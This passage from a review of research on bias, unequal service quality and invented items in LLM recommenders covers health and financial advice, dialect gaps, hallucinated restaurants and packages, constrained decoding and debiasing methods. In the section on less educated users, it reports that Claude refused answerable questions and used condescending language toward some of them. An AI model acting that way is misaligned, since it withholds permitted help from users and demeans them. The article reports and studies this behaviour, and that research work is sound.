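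Mahajan used a language model to judge pairs of answers to women and men, and it labelled about 96% of the pairs without district information as biased. In her examples, GPT-4o told men to network for jobs and women to join local self-help groups. But the 96% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge would label two answers to the same man as biased. In OpenAI's study, a judge that could see the users' names was unreliable.

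### Health advice to clinicians and to patients

*Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (Omar et al., 2025, *Nature Medicine*) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. The clinical details stayed the same across 32 versions of each case, one without demographic information and 31 with different demographic labels. The models gave more than 1.7 million answers in total.

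The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients with high incomes, and more often limited patients with low or middle incomes to basic tests or none.

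Some of these differences mean more care for disadvantaged patients, and others mean less. An unnecessary invasive procedure exposes a patient to risk, an unnecessary psychiatric assessment may distract from the patient's physical complaint, and a missed scan can delay a diagnosis. The study compared the models' answers with doctors' judgments as well as with the unlabeled version of each case, so it can show that some recommendations were inappropriate, not just different.

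The cases describe a patient to the model, as a clinician would. They don't test first-person fairness, because the user is the clinician and the model assesses the patient. A clinician can also examine the patient and reject a recommendation. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no test results and may have no other adviser. The chatbot can't order a scan, but it can influence whether that person goes to a hospital.

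A Black patient who consults a chatbot may therefore not be told to seek urgent care more often, even though the cases labeled "Black" were. Tonneau and colleagues found that the effect can depend on how the user signals their race. A test of advice to patients has to use messages that patients might write and check whether the answers send the right people to a doctor.

### Short prompts and detailed ones

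Critics can object that the prompts in these audits are artificial. When a prompt contains little except "I am a woman", the model has almost nothing else to base its answer on. A real user might give their income, experience and plans, which could make the model less likely to rely on stereotypes.

Several results support this objection. Foltyn and Olsson found that more information about the investor reduced the gender gap but did not remove it. The kind of information also seems to matter, since Salinas, Haim and Nyarko found that a relevant number in the prompt could counteract the bias, while descriptive details had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased it. In real conversations, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues found much smaller salary differences between demographic groups than Born and colleagues did.

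But that comparison also changes how much demographic information the models received. The real conversations usually didn't state the user's gender or race, so the models either inferred it or missed it. The experiments by Born and colleagues gave candidates a stated gender or a name with matching pronouns. A chatbot that has stored a user's name and pronouns is closer to the experiments, however long the conversation is.

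Giving a model more detail does not always remove the differences. Omar and colleagues' cases contained the clinical facts needed for a decision, and the labels still changed the recommendations. Choukhmane and colleagues found that gender labels had an effect in prompts written by ordinary people. The effect was 0.54 percentage points, less than a third of the gap that Foltyn and Olsson found, but the two figures are not fully comparable because one is a change to an existing portfolio and the other is a recommended allocation.

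Real prompts can also be short. People surveyed by Choukhmane and colleagues described their finances in an average of 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. When the researchers replaced these prompts with a detailed one of their own, GPT-5.2 gave better advice about spending after a job loss, but they did not test whether the extra detail also reduced the effect of gender.

An audit that changes only a demographic label in its prompts doesn't measure differences in what people ask, even if the prompts are realistic. Those differences accounted for most of the gender gap in advice about stock funds.

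## Whether errors fall more heavily on some users

Comparing lists shows whether people receive different suggestions, but not whether some people receive worse ones. A quality-of-service gap is a difference between groups in how well a system works, such as how often its suggestions are real, relevant and accurate. Suppose a chatbot answers a neutral request with ten real restaurants. It then gives each of two groups of users a list with six of those restaurants and four others.

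| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants also on the neutral list | 6 | 6 |
| New restaurants that exist | 3 | 2 |
| Invented restaurants | 1 | 2 |
| Jaccard similarity to the neutral list | 6/14 = 0.43 | 6/14 = 0.43 |
| Share invented | 10% | 20% |

SNSR is zero because both lists are equally far from the neutral one, but group B gets twice as many invented restaurants. Conversely, two lists with nothing in common may be equally accurate.

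A gap in error rates between groups can arise because a model answers the same question less accurately for one group, or because one group asks more of the questions that the model answers badly for everyone. A counterfactual audit does not detect the second cause.

### The same question in different dialects

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested Rufus, a shopping assistant that Amazon opened to US customers in September 2024. The researchers started with questions that Amazon had published as examples, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. A rule-based program rewrote each question in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers also removed capital letters, then removed punctuation, then added typos. This produced 720 prompts (30 questions in 24 versions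 each), which they typed into Amazon's app by hand.

Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same prompts in standard American English. The clearest failure came when questions left out the verb "to be", as is common in African American and Singaporean English. Rufus usually answered "Is this jacket machine washable?" from the product page, but it usually responded to "This jacket machine washable?" by searching for other jackets. It failed on 25 of 36 product questions without the verb (69%) and on 6 of 108 with it (6%). These 144 prompts appear to come from only six original questions, so the percentages could be quite different for other products.

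The jackets were real but did not answer the question, so most of these failures were not hallucinations. But a typo could produce a falsehood. When "OLED TVs" was mistyped as "olde TVs", Rufus described the TVs as known for their vintage look.

A program, rather than speakers of these dialects, produced the dialect prompts, so the audit shows a bias against certain kinds of text, not directly against Black Americans or Singaporeans. Real users may use fewer dialect features, or different ones. The program also left many of the Chicano English prompts unchanged, so the lack of a significant gap for that dialect is weak evidence of equal service.

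The dialect of a request can also change what a model recommends. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues, 2026), models chose 20 restaurants from a list of 100 Indian and 100 American ones taken from Yelp's data. Llama 3.1 70B chose about six more Indian restaurants when the request mixed Hindi and English than when it was in Southern American English. The researchers did not measure whether users would have liked the choices.

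### Users described as less educated or less fluent

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. In one experiment, they changed the user's education and country but kept the biography's hobbies and wording nearly the same. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly.

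| User | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude did much worse only when the user was both Iranian and less educated. GPT-4's performance barely changed. Llama did far worse with any biography, and its score for the educated American was almost as low as for the less educated Iranian, so neither education nor nationality explains its decline.

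Refusals explain part of the drop in Claude's score, because they count as failures. Across the main experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography. The researchers also found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of the responses they examined from Claude to less educated users. In one, Claude refused to answer because the question seemed outside the user's experience in a "small village". Claude answered some of the same questions correctly for other users, so more training text about the subject would not have fixed the problem.

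These are old models, and the test covered facts rather than recommendations. The researchers acknowledge that some of the biographies were caricatures. One begins, "I come from small village in Russia, not much school there". A chatbot's stored memories could contain similar information in a less exaggerated form. A name alone is a much weaker cue, and OpenAI's study found no significant difference in answer quality by name.

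### Whether personal attributes make recommendations less useful

According to Rampisela's *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025), user fairness typically concerns whether recommendations are more effective for some users than for others.

*Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) compared recommendations with the later choices of 300 users of a job site and 300 readers of a news site. Three small models were given ten items from each user's history and asked for five more. The prompt called the person "this user" or used a pronoun or a role instead. For jobs, the score measures how close in meaning the suggested titles were to those the person applied for, and higher scores mean closer matches.

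| Description of the user | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| This user | 0.439 | 0.419 | 0.393 |
| A working professional | 0.433 | 0.415 | 0.396 |
| A college student | 0.402 | 0.419 | 0.383 |
| A senior citizen | 0.396 | 0.413 | 0.357 |
| A parent of young children | 0.398 | 0.406 | 0.324 |

Pronouns hardly affected usefulness. Roles had a larger effect, especially on Mistral, whose score for parents was 17% below its neutral score.

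For news, roles replaced nearly all the titles on the neutral list, yet Rotar and colleagues report an average loss in usefulness of only 0.011. That average includes three sets of prompts that told the models to avoid bias. With the ordinary prompt, all six roles lowered usefulness in all three models, by an average of 0.012 for Gemma, 0.069 for Llama and 0.085 for Mistral.

This test assigned every role to every person, so most of the roles were false. Worse recommendations are unsurprising when a 30-year-old's prompt says "a senior citizen". The results show how a label affects the recommendations, but not whether real parents or older people get worse ones.

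In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on film, job and music recommendations, with and without three of each user's real attributes, such as gender, age and country. The table shows the percentage of users for whom at least one of ten recommendations matched a later choice.

| Model | Films: without → with | Jobs: without → with | Music: without → with |
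|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 37.7 → 35.8 | 5.4 → 3.3 | 65.8 → 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.0 → 26.9 | 4.4 → 2.1 | 60.9 → 61.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 34.2 → 34.0 | 5.7 → 4.4 | 45.1 → 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.3 → 37.1 | 6.5 → 5.7 | 37.5 → 31.7 |

Rampisela and colleagues conclude that attributes generally had little effect, except on Ministral's music recommendations. The film results fit that conclusion, but Qwen's six-point drop for music is also too large to be chance in a sample of 16,611 users. All four models did worse on jobs, but successes were so rare among the 523 users that these differences are uncertain.

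GLM-4 served some groups of users worse than others even when the prompt left out their attributes. The researchers divided the music listeners into 29 groups by gender, age and continent, and scored the recommendations from 0 to 1, with more credit for matches near the top. Without attributes, GLM-4 averaged 0.46 across all users but only 0.24 across the worst-served quarter of the groups. Some groups had a single member, so part of this gap is due to chance.

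The study's main finding is that individuals' scores can differ widely even when group averages are fair. It measures inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same score and approaches 1 when one person has everything. For GLM-4's film recommendations, the index was 0.13 between groups and 0.71 between individuals. But only 37.7% of users had any match. If those users all had the same score and everyone else had zero, the index would be 0.62 (1 − 0.377), even if every user had had the same chance of a match. Most of the inequality between individuals could therefore arise because matches are rare.

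Models can also invent facts about the user. In some systems, a model uses each person's history to write a profile for the recommender. *EchoTrace* (2026) compared such profiles with what MovieLens users had reported, and found that 25% of the genders and 93% of the occupations were wrong. Some sets of profiles also overstated the majority gender's share of users. If a service had 75 men and 25 women and the model labeled everyone male, 25% of the labels would be wrong, and all of those errors would be about women.

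### Prompts in other languages

*Multilingual Prompts in LLM-Based Recommenders* (2024) reports that an already trained recommender was less accurate with prompts in Spanish and Turkish than in English. On music data, accuracy fell by about 15% for Spanish and 29% for Turkish. In the original model, ten recommendations included the right item for 5.9% of users with English prompts, 5.2% with Spanish and 4.6% with Turkish. These rates would match 64, 57 and 50 successes in a sample of 1,090 users, so chance may explain part of the gap. In a retrained version, the rates were 4.1%, 4.1% and 4.6%. The gap closed because the English and Spanish results got worse, while the Turkish result stayed the same.

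Asking in English does not always get the user a better answer. *CulturALL* (2026) tested models in 14 languages on questions about everyday situations in particular cultures. Translating the questions into English lowered accuracy by about 8%, to 36.4%, perhaps because translation removed cultural details. A person who asks for a local dish in the local language may therefore get a better answer than someone who asks in English, even if the model is worse at general tasks in that language.

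### Rare items and the people who ask about them

Unequal errors can arise even if a model ignores who the user is. A group's error rate is an average over what its members ask about:

Error rate for a group = Σ (share of its questions on topic t) × (error rate on topic t)

Suppose a model invents 10% of the restaurants it recommends in well-documented towns and 40% of those it recommends in obscure ones. If 20% of one group's questions are about obscure towns, 16% of the restaurants recommended to that group will be invented. For a group that asks about obscure towns 60% of the time, 28% will be invented. People whose towns, tastes or languages rarely appear in training text would then get more errors.

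*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) tested the effect of place by asking five models for ten restaurants near each of 304 neighborhoods in five US cities, on behalf of 320 imaginary users. On average, 31.1% of the distinct names matched no local restaurant. The rate was higher in neighborhoods with fewer restaurant visits, fewer Yelp reviews and fewer college graduates. Newer models had lower rates (24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, compared with 35.2% for GPT-4o mini). But adding web search to GPT-6 Luna significantly reduced the rate in only two of the five cities.

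With the other characteristics held constant, richer neighborhoods had higher error rates, so the pattern was not simply worse service for poor areas. Chen and colleagues suggest that these neighborhoods may have more small restaurants that residents know but few people write about online.

The measure counts distinct names, so a famous restaurant recommended to 300 users counts as much as an invented one recommended to a single user. The share of invented restaurants that a typical user sees may therefore be lower than 31.1%. The reference database may also be less complete in places with little online information, which would lead the matcher to reject more real restaurants there. When the researchers repeated the match with listings from 2026, the neighborhood rates correlated with the original ones at 0.986, so new openings are an unlikely explanation. However, both sets of listings could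 miss the same poorly documented restaurants.

Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, found that AI assistants rarely invented places in Bali. He checked answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all using web search, against a list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars. By his count, 0.08% of more than 12,000 mentions were of invented places, while the assistants recommended permanently closed places 93 times. Unlike Chen and colleagues, he looked up unmatched names again before treating them as invented. All the questions were in English and concerned areas popular with foreign visitors, so the result may not hold for residents who ask in Indonesian about less-visited towns. Norly, which funded and conducted the study, has a commercial interest in the subject.

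Missing information can also make advice less complete without making it false. In Bali, places with more reviews or their own website were more likely to appear in the answers, and at least 85.6% of all places never appeared. According to the summary in *Web search in Latin America* (2026), *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) found that travel recommendations for poorer countries named fewer places and gave less detail.

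Two studies of geographic knowledge, neither of which tested recommendations, found a similar pattern. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) had models reconstruct routes, and some did up to 50% worse in Africa than in North America. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) found worse results for Cairo, Kabul and Sucre than for large, well-documented cities.

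The evidence is strong for some steps from rare items to unequal errors and missing for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models make more errors about obscure items | Tested by Niimi for research papers and by Chen and colleagues for neighborhoods, though neither could observe the training text |
| People with unusual tastes get more invented items | Tested in part by Ravikumar: Mistral recommended more toys from outside the catalog to users whose next toy was unpopular, but some of those toys may be real |
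| Demographic groups differ in how often they ask about obscure items | Inferred |
| Some demographic groups therefore get more invented items | Inferred |

Users with short histories may also receive more errors. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 gave invalid catalog numbers for 7.44% of its beauty recommendations when given only five past items, and for almost none when given the full history. However, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had low rates even with short histories, so the effect depends on the model.

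Direct evidence on hallucination rates by user group is scarce. *Whose Journey Matters?* (2024), which examined travel advice for users of different ethnicities and genders, found that models had presented Ben Caldwell, a cultural figure, as a soul food restaurant. This error may combine an invention with a stereotype, but one example can't show whether some users get more such errors than others. Chen and colleagues' design could provide hallucination rates by user group, because all 320 imaginary users asked about every neighborhood, but their published rates pool the users and compare only the neighborhoods.

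## What reduces invented items and demographic differences

The methods that succeed in reducing invented items tie each suggestion to a list of items known to exist, which is called grounding. For example, a company that runs its own model can make it name only items in the catalog. By contrast, Ravikumar found that discarding low-confidence suggestions barely lowered the hallucination rate. No comparable list exists for checking fairness, and attempts to reduce demographic differences have been much less reliable.

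### Three ways to ground a recommendation

One way to remove invented items is to replace each with the closest real item after the model finishes. Suppose a model recommending from a catalog of 5,000 films suggests *Arrival 2*, which doesn't exist. A program converts that title and every catalog title into vectors and picks the closest catalog title. The replacement is always a real film, but it may be one the user has already seen, such as *Arrival*.

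Constrained decoding stops the invented title from forming at all. It uses the same kind of branching tree that engineers build for item codes, but made from the tokens of catalog titles. The program rules out every token that can't lead to a catalog title and scales up the probabilities of the others:

P′(token) = P(token) ÷ (total probability of the allowed tokens)

Suppose the model has written "The Ma", and the only catalog titles that start this way are *The Matrix* and *The Martian*. If the model gives "trix" a probability of 0.2 and "rtian" 0.1, the program raises these to 2/3 and 1/3.

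The third method is to train the model on item codes and apply the tree to them. The model has to learn the codes from scratch because they don't appear in ordinary text.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, compared the three methods in a system called RecLM, built on Llama 3 8B. They trained the model to write a special marker before each item and another after it. In the first version, the program inserts the catalog item that best matches the model's internal numbers at the opening marker, so the model never writes a title. In the second, another model first shortens the catalog's titles, and the trained model then writes a title under the tree constraint. In the third, the trained model writes each item as four codes, each with 256 possible values.

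The table shows how often ten recommendations included the item the user chose next. The share of suggestions outside the catalog (OOD@10) is in parentheses.

| System | Video games | Films and TV | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 3.8% (16.1%) | 0.5% (61.2%) | 0.3% (89.6%) |
| Llama, fine-tuned but unconstrained | 7.3% (1.8%) | 13.3% (17.5%) | 4.0% (35.9%) |
| RecLM, nearest item | 6.0% (0%) | 11.5% (0%) | 6.0% (0%) |
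| RecLM, constrained titles | 8.7% (0%) | 14.7% (0%) | 6.6% (0%) |
| RecLM, item codes | 7.3% (0%) | 17.0% (0%) | 7.1% (0%) |
| SASRec, a conventional recommender | 6.9% | 15.1% | 5.9% |

All three versions of RecLM reached an OOD rate of zero. GPT-4o's OOD rate for toys was 90%, which is higher than any rate Ravikumar found. But this catalog had about 50,000 toys and Ravikumar's had 890,874, so more of the real toys GPT-4o named would have been missing from the smaller catalog.

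The constraint also made the recommendations more accurate. When Liao and colleagues added only the tree to the fine-tuned Llama, its success rate for toys rose from 4.0% to 5.8%. Without the tree, more than a third of its toy suggestions were outside the catalog and about a third were repeats. Adding the tree freed those places for other toys.

The nearest-item version was the least accurate of the three on every dataset. Liao and colleagues suggest that a small mismatch between the model's numbers and the catalog's can lead to the wrong item, whereas a constrained title uses the model's probabilities at every token. Training the nearest-item version on the toys dataset also cut its score on a test of school mathematics from 78% to 34%, while the constrained-title version still scored 77%.

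Constraining titles slowed generation by 5% to 8%, and searching a catalog of a million items took hardly longer than searching one of 10,000. However, the constraint applies only between the markers. When the researchers only told an untrained Llama to write the markers, it sometimes left them out, and 3% to 12% of its suggestions were outside the catalog. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, so a customer using someone else's chatbot can't apply it.

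### Blocking invented software packages

Software packages suit this method because registries publish the full list of names. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks a model's output for the command that installs Python packages. When the command appears, the tool restricts the next tokens to those that can complete one of 706,618 names registered on PyPI, but it doesn't restrict the rest of the answer.

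They tested it on five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024, and compared it with methods that only discourage invention. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist.

| Model | No help | Real names added to the prompt | Model checks its own answer | PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 0% |
| CodeLlama | 6.3% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 0% |
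| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 0% |

On a different set of prompts, fine-tuning reduced DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a general coding test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left that score unchanged, as expected, because it acts only on installation commands. It made answers 7% to 28% slower.

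A registered package can still be the wrong one. Google's Protocol Buffers package is called "protobuf" on PyPI. If a model asked for it starts to write "google-protobuf", which is not registered, the tool blocks that name. But the model has already written "google-" and can't go back, so it has to finish with another registered name that starts with "google-". The tests measured whether the names were registered, not whether the packages suited the task.

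The tool also doesn't protect users from slopsquatting once an attacker has registered an invented name, because the name is then on the list. A company can reduce this risk by supplying a shorter list of packages it has vetted. The tool doesn't yet cover names that a model writes elsewhere, such as in a file that lists a project's dependencies.

### What a zero rate leaves open

The constraint applies only to the title. After the closing marker, the model can again generate any token, so it can still give a real film the wrong plot or a real shoe the wrong price.

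The match may also be poor. In RecLM's best result for films, the ten recommendations included the film the user chose next for only 17% of users. Some of the others might have liked their recommendations anyway, but an OOD rate of zero is not evidence that they did.

Recommended items can be real but unavailable to the user. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) describes a search engine that Uber is building for its food delivery service. Its model writes a whole page of restaurants and dishes as codes. Every restaurant has to deliver to the user's address, every dish has to be on that restaurant's menu, and each chain can appear only once. The list of allowed codes therefore differs between users and shrinks as the page fills.

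Only about one in ten billion well-formed codes belongs to a real restaurant or dish. When Fang and colleagues removed the catalog tree and the other lists, the model still filled every slot on the page, but none of the restaurants existed. At first, enforcing all the rules made each token take about five times as long to generate as it did with no constraint. The engineers reduced this to about 1.7 times.

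*Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes how a tree can also exclude items for other reasons, such as age. *GrocLM* (2026) reports that a grocery recommender can offer new product categories after an update to the tree, without retraining. But a model may recommend new items badly. When Liao and colleagues tested RecLM's constrained titles on films it had not seen in training, the success rate was 4.2%, compared with 14.7% in the main test. Part of that drop may be because the test also used new users with shorter histories.

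A recommender that suggests only items in its catalog can still treat users unequally. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, trained Llama 3 8B to recommend films under a tree constraint and found no suggestions outside the catalog. They then gave the model the same viewing histories twice, once describing the user as male and once as female. The two lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.81, which means they shared about nine films in ten.

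That difference is small, and gender may not fully explain it. Rewording the request without mentioning any attribute changed the lists more, reducing their similarity to 0.75, although that test used an earlier version of the model.

### Instructions to avoid bias

The easiest way to reduce demographic differences is to leave the user's demographic attribute out of the prompt. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) calls this a straightforward solution. Leaving it out doesn't help when the user's history or wording reveals the attribute, or when the user has mentioned it in the conversation.

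Telling the model to be fair is another option that needs no access to its weights. Rotar and colleagues tested three such instructions for job and news recommendations. The first told the model that it was an unbiased recommender that does not discriminate by gender, age or other sensitive attributes. The second asked it to reflect on possible biases and make sure its recommendations did not favor or disfavor any group. The third was like the second but named the attribute, such as gender.

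The researchers signaled gender with a pronoun and age with a role such as "a senior citizen". They compared each group's list with the neutral list produced under the same instruction. The table shows the SNSR for jobs, based on Jaccard similarity.

| Attribute and model | No instruction | Unbiased role | Reflect on bias | Name the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Gemma 2 9B | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
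| Gender, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Gender, Mistral 7B | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| Age, Gemma 2 9B | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Age, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Age, Mistral 7B | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |

The three instructions to avoid bias reduced the age gap in eight of nine cases but increased the gender gap in seven of nine. On Gemma, each instruction roughly tripled the gender gap. Rotar and colleagues conclude that telling models to avoid bias improves fairness, but for jobs this is true mainly of age.

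Rotar and colleagues got their best result for age on Llama, where the instruction to reflect on bias cut SNSV by 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054. SNSV can also fall when every group's list moves away from the neutral one, so this drop does not show that the instruction removed 74% of the effect of age. They found that lists for different ages stayed closest to the neutral list under the instruction that named the attribute, even though that instruction did not give the lowest SNSV.

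The improvement also made the job recommendations less useful. The paper's text and its table of usefulness scores differ on which instruction made Llama's recommendations least useful, probably because the table's column headings are in the wrong order. The instruction to reflect on bias lowered the average score for the four age roles by 29% if the headings are correct, or by 11% if the text is correct.

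For news, the SNSR for age was at most 0.011 with each instruction and without an instruction, but only because every age group's list had almost nothing in common with the neutral list.

To check whether the instructions overcorrected, the researchers counted male and female words in the recommended headlines. When the prompt used "her" and told the model to avoid gender bias, female words became disproportionately common. Some lists became mainly stories about women's achievements and women's sports, while the lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. A user whose history showed no special interest in these subjects would get them because of a pronoun, which the instruction was supposed to prevent. Mentioning gender in the instruction probably draws attention to it, since the instruction that asked for fairness without naming an attribute produced the most balanced wording.

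### Balancing the training data

A company that fine-tunes its own model can also change the training examples. In the data that Goksu and colleagues used, men outnumbered women by 3,620 to 1,375. The researchers trained one version of their film recommender on equal numbers of examples from men and women, and another on equal numbers from people under 35 and people 35 or older.

Gender balancing made every gender measure worse. The similarity between the lists for "male" and "female" fell from 0.81 to 0.79, SNSR rose from 0.052 to 0.064, and the difference between men's and women's success rates grew from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points. Accuracy also dropped, with the overall success rate falling from 12.5% to 11.3%. Age balancing barely reduced accuracy and narrowed the difference in success rates from 0.69 to 0.38 percentage points, but SNSR rose from 0.002 to 0.008.

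These results come from one training run per version. With this many men and women, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of about one percentage point, so chance could explain both the 0.45 and 1.21 point differences. The experiment gives no reason to expect balanced data to reduce the gender difference, but it doesn't show that balancing widens it.

### Removing an attribute from the model's internal numbers

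Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, modify the model itself to try to delete its identity signal, whereas the steering used by Neplenbroek and colleagues adds a signal for a chosen identity. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) lists Cui, Wang and Ning's method among those that avoid retraining a whole model.

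The method starts from h, the row of numbers with which the model summarizes a prompt. A probe learns a set of weights w that predicts the user's gender from h. The program then subtracts the part of h that lies in the direction of w:

h* = h − [(w · h) ÷ (w · w)] × w

The dot means multiplying the two rows number by number and adding the results. If h is (3, 4) for a woman and (−3, 4) for a man, and w is (1, 0), both become (0, 4), and the probe can no longer distinguish them. A new probe may still detect gender in another direction, so the program repeats the step until probes do little better than guessing. Before training the probes, it adds a little random noise and thousands of extra numbers computed from h with cosines, so that the probes can also detect more complicated patterns.

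Deleting several attributes this way could remove much of the model's information about taste, so in these cases the researchers keep the original weights frozen and add small trainable components called gated adapters. One gate sets how strongly to remove each attribute for a given prompt. Another controls small corrections meant to restore information useful for recommending.

The researchers measured fairness by training a fresh probe on the finished model. Its AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, and 0.5 is pure guessing. The leakage gap is the average distance from 0.5 across the groups of an attribute:

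Leakage gap = average of |AUC − 0.5|

The next table shows results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that recommended films based on viewing histories. Accuracy is the share of users for whom the model's top choice among 100 candidates was the film they watched next.

| Attributes removed | Accuracy | Leakage gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 0.219 (gender), 0.191 (age), 0.124 (occupation) |
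| Gender | 39.7% | 0.009 |
| Age | 38.2% | 0.006 |
| Occupation | 38.6% | 0.017 |
| All three, with gated adapters | 56.1% | 0.0017 (average) |

Removing gender reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Men's and women's viewing histories differ on average, so removing gender probably also removes some information about taste.

Removing all three attributes appears both fairer and far more accurate than removing one, which is hard to reconcile with the method's formula. The strengths in the first gate add up to 1, so if each attribute gets one-third, the program subtracts only a third of each signal. A probe should still be able to read the weakened signals. Cui and colleagues do not explain why the leakage gap nevertheless fell almost to zero, so this result needs to be repeated.

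In a test on data from an African insurance company, the method kept accuracy between 54% and 57%, compared with 58% before. UP5, an older method that trains the model against a second model trained to detect the attribute, scored 81% to 83%. UP5 uses a different underlying model, which may explain much of the gap.

The leakage gap is a measure of the model's internal numbers, not its recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a probe's predictions often didn't match what a model wrote, so men and women with similar histories may still get different films when the leakage gap is low. Cui and colleagues do not report a comparison of the films recommended to such men and women.

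### When the user wants a difference

Cui and colleagues call a recommender fair if changing a person's group would not change their chance of getting any given list. By that definition, a model that recommends colleges is unfair if it adds a historically Black university because a student wrote, "Keep in mind that I am Black". A model that could no longer represent race would not act on the request, so the student would have to name the universities herself.

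The gate can adjust the strength of removal for each prompt, so in principle it could keep an attribute that the user wants considered. But the researchers trained it only to predict the next item, not to recognize requests to consider an attribute, and did not test it on such requests.

Instructions can cause the same problem. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which require treating two groups differently. One asks which headwear a shop with a no-hats rule could refuse to let a job applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to accommodate religious practice. They used two scores:

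Difference awareness = (differences correctly identified) ÷ (questions with a real difference)

Contextual awareness = (differences correctly identified) ÷ (those + answers that claim a difference where there is none)

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests, most of which reward equal treatment, but seldom above 0.75 on these newer ones. When the researchers told three larger models to be unbiased, difference awareness fell in nearly every test. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. When told to pay more attention to differences, the models showed more difference awareness but also claimed differences that did not exist.

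Splitting the task into two steps may work better. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what to do about it in one step. Asking for the relevant differences first and the decision second significantly improved results for ten models on four benchmarks, though none of these tested recommendations. A film service could try this by first asking the model whether anything about the user's identity matters to the request, and then asking for films.

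### Checking existence and choosing a standard

To prevent invented items, a company must also decide which list of items to check recommendations against. A program can then block any name that isn't on the list, and two engineers using the same list will get the same result.

A fair recommender must make something equal across groups, but the options for what to equalize conflict. A streaming service could give men and women with the same history the same films, but then it could not honor a woman's request for films about women's lives. It could instead aim for equal success rates, which allows the lists to differ but may require making recommendations worse for the group that currently gets better ones. Or it could let a demographic attribute affect recommendations only when the user asks, which is closest to what Kantharuban and colleagues defend, but then it must decide which messages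 count as asking.

The choice of fairness measure also determines whether a method appears to work. Age balancing made Goksu and colleagues' recommender fairer as measured by the difference in success rates, but less fair as measured by SNSR. Further measurement cannot settle which result should count, because the two metrics measure different things.

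## Harms to users that have been documented

A bad suggestion harms a user only if the model gives it, the user sees and acts on it, and the user ends up worse off than they would have been with better advice. Documenting harm requires evidence of each step.

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The model gives a bad or unequal suggestion | Answers saved during a test |
| A user sees it | The user's own chat, or a page with readers |
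| The user acts on it | A journey, a purchase or a salary request |
| The user loses something | Lost money or time, an injury, lower pay |

Most research on hallucination and bias examines the advice that models give, without establishing whether anyone acted on it. For example, the British consumer organization Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about subjects such as personal finance, health and travel, and warned that some of the advice could be costly to anyone who followed it. The researchers asked the questions themselves, so the test doesn't show that any user followed the advice.

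Evidence about the later steps comes mainly from news reports and surveys. A news report can prove that a kind of loss happens but not how often, because editors pick unusual cases and few people contact reporters about small losses, such as a wasted afternoon.

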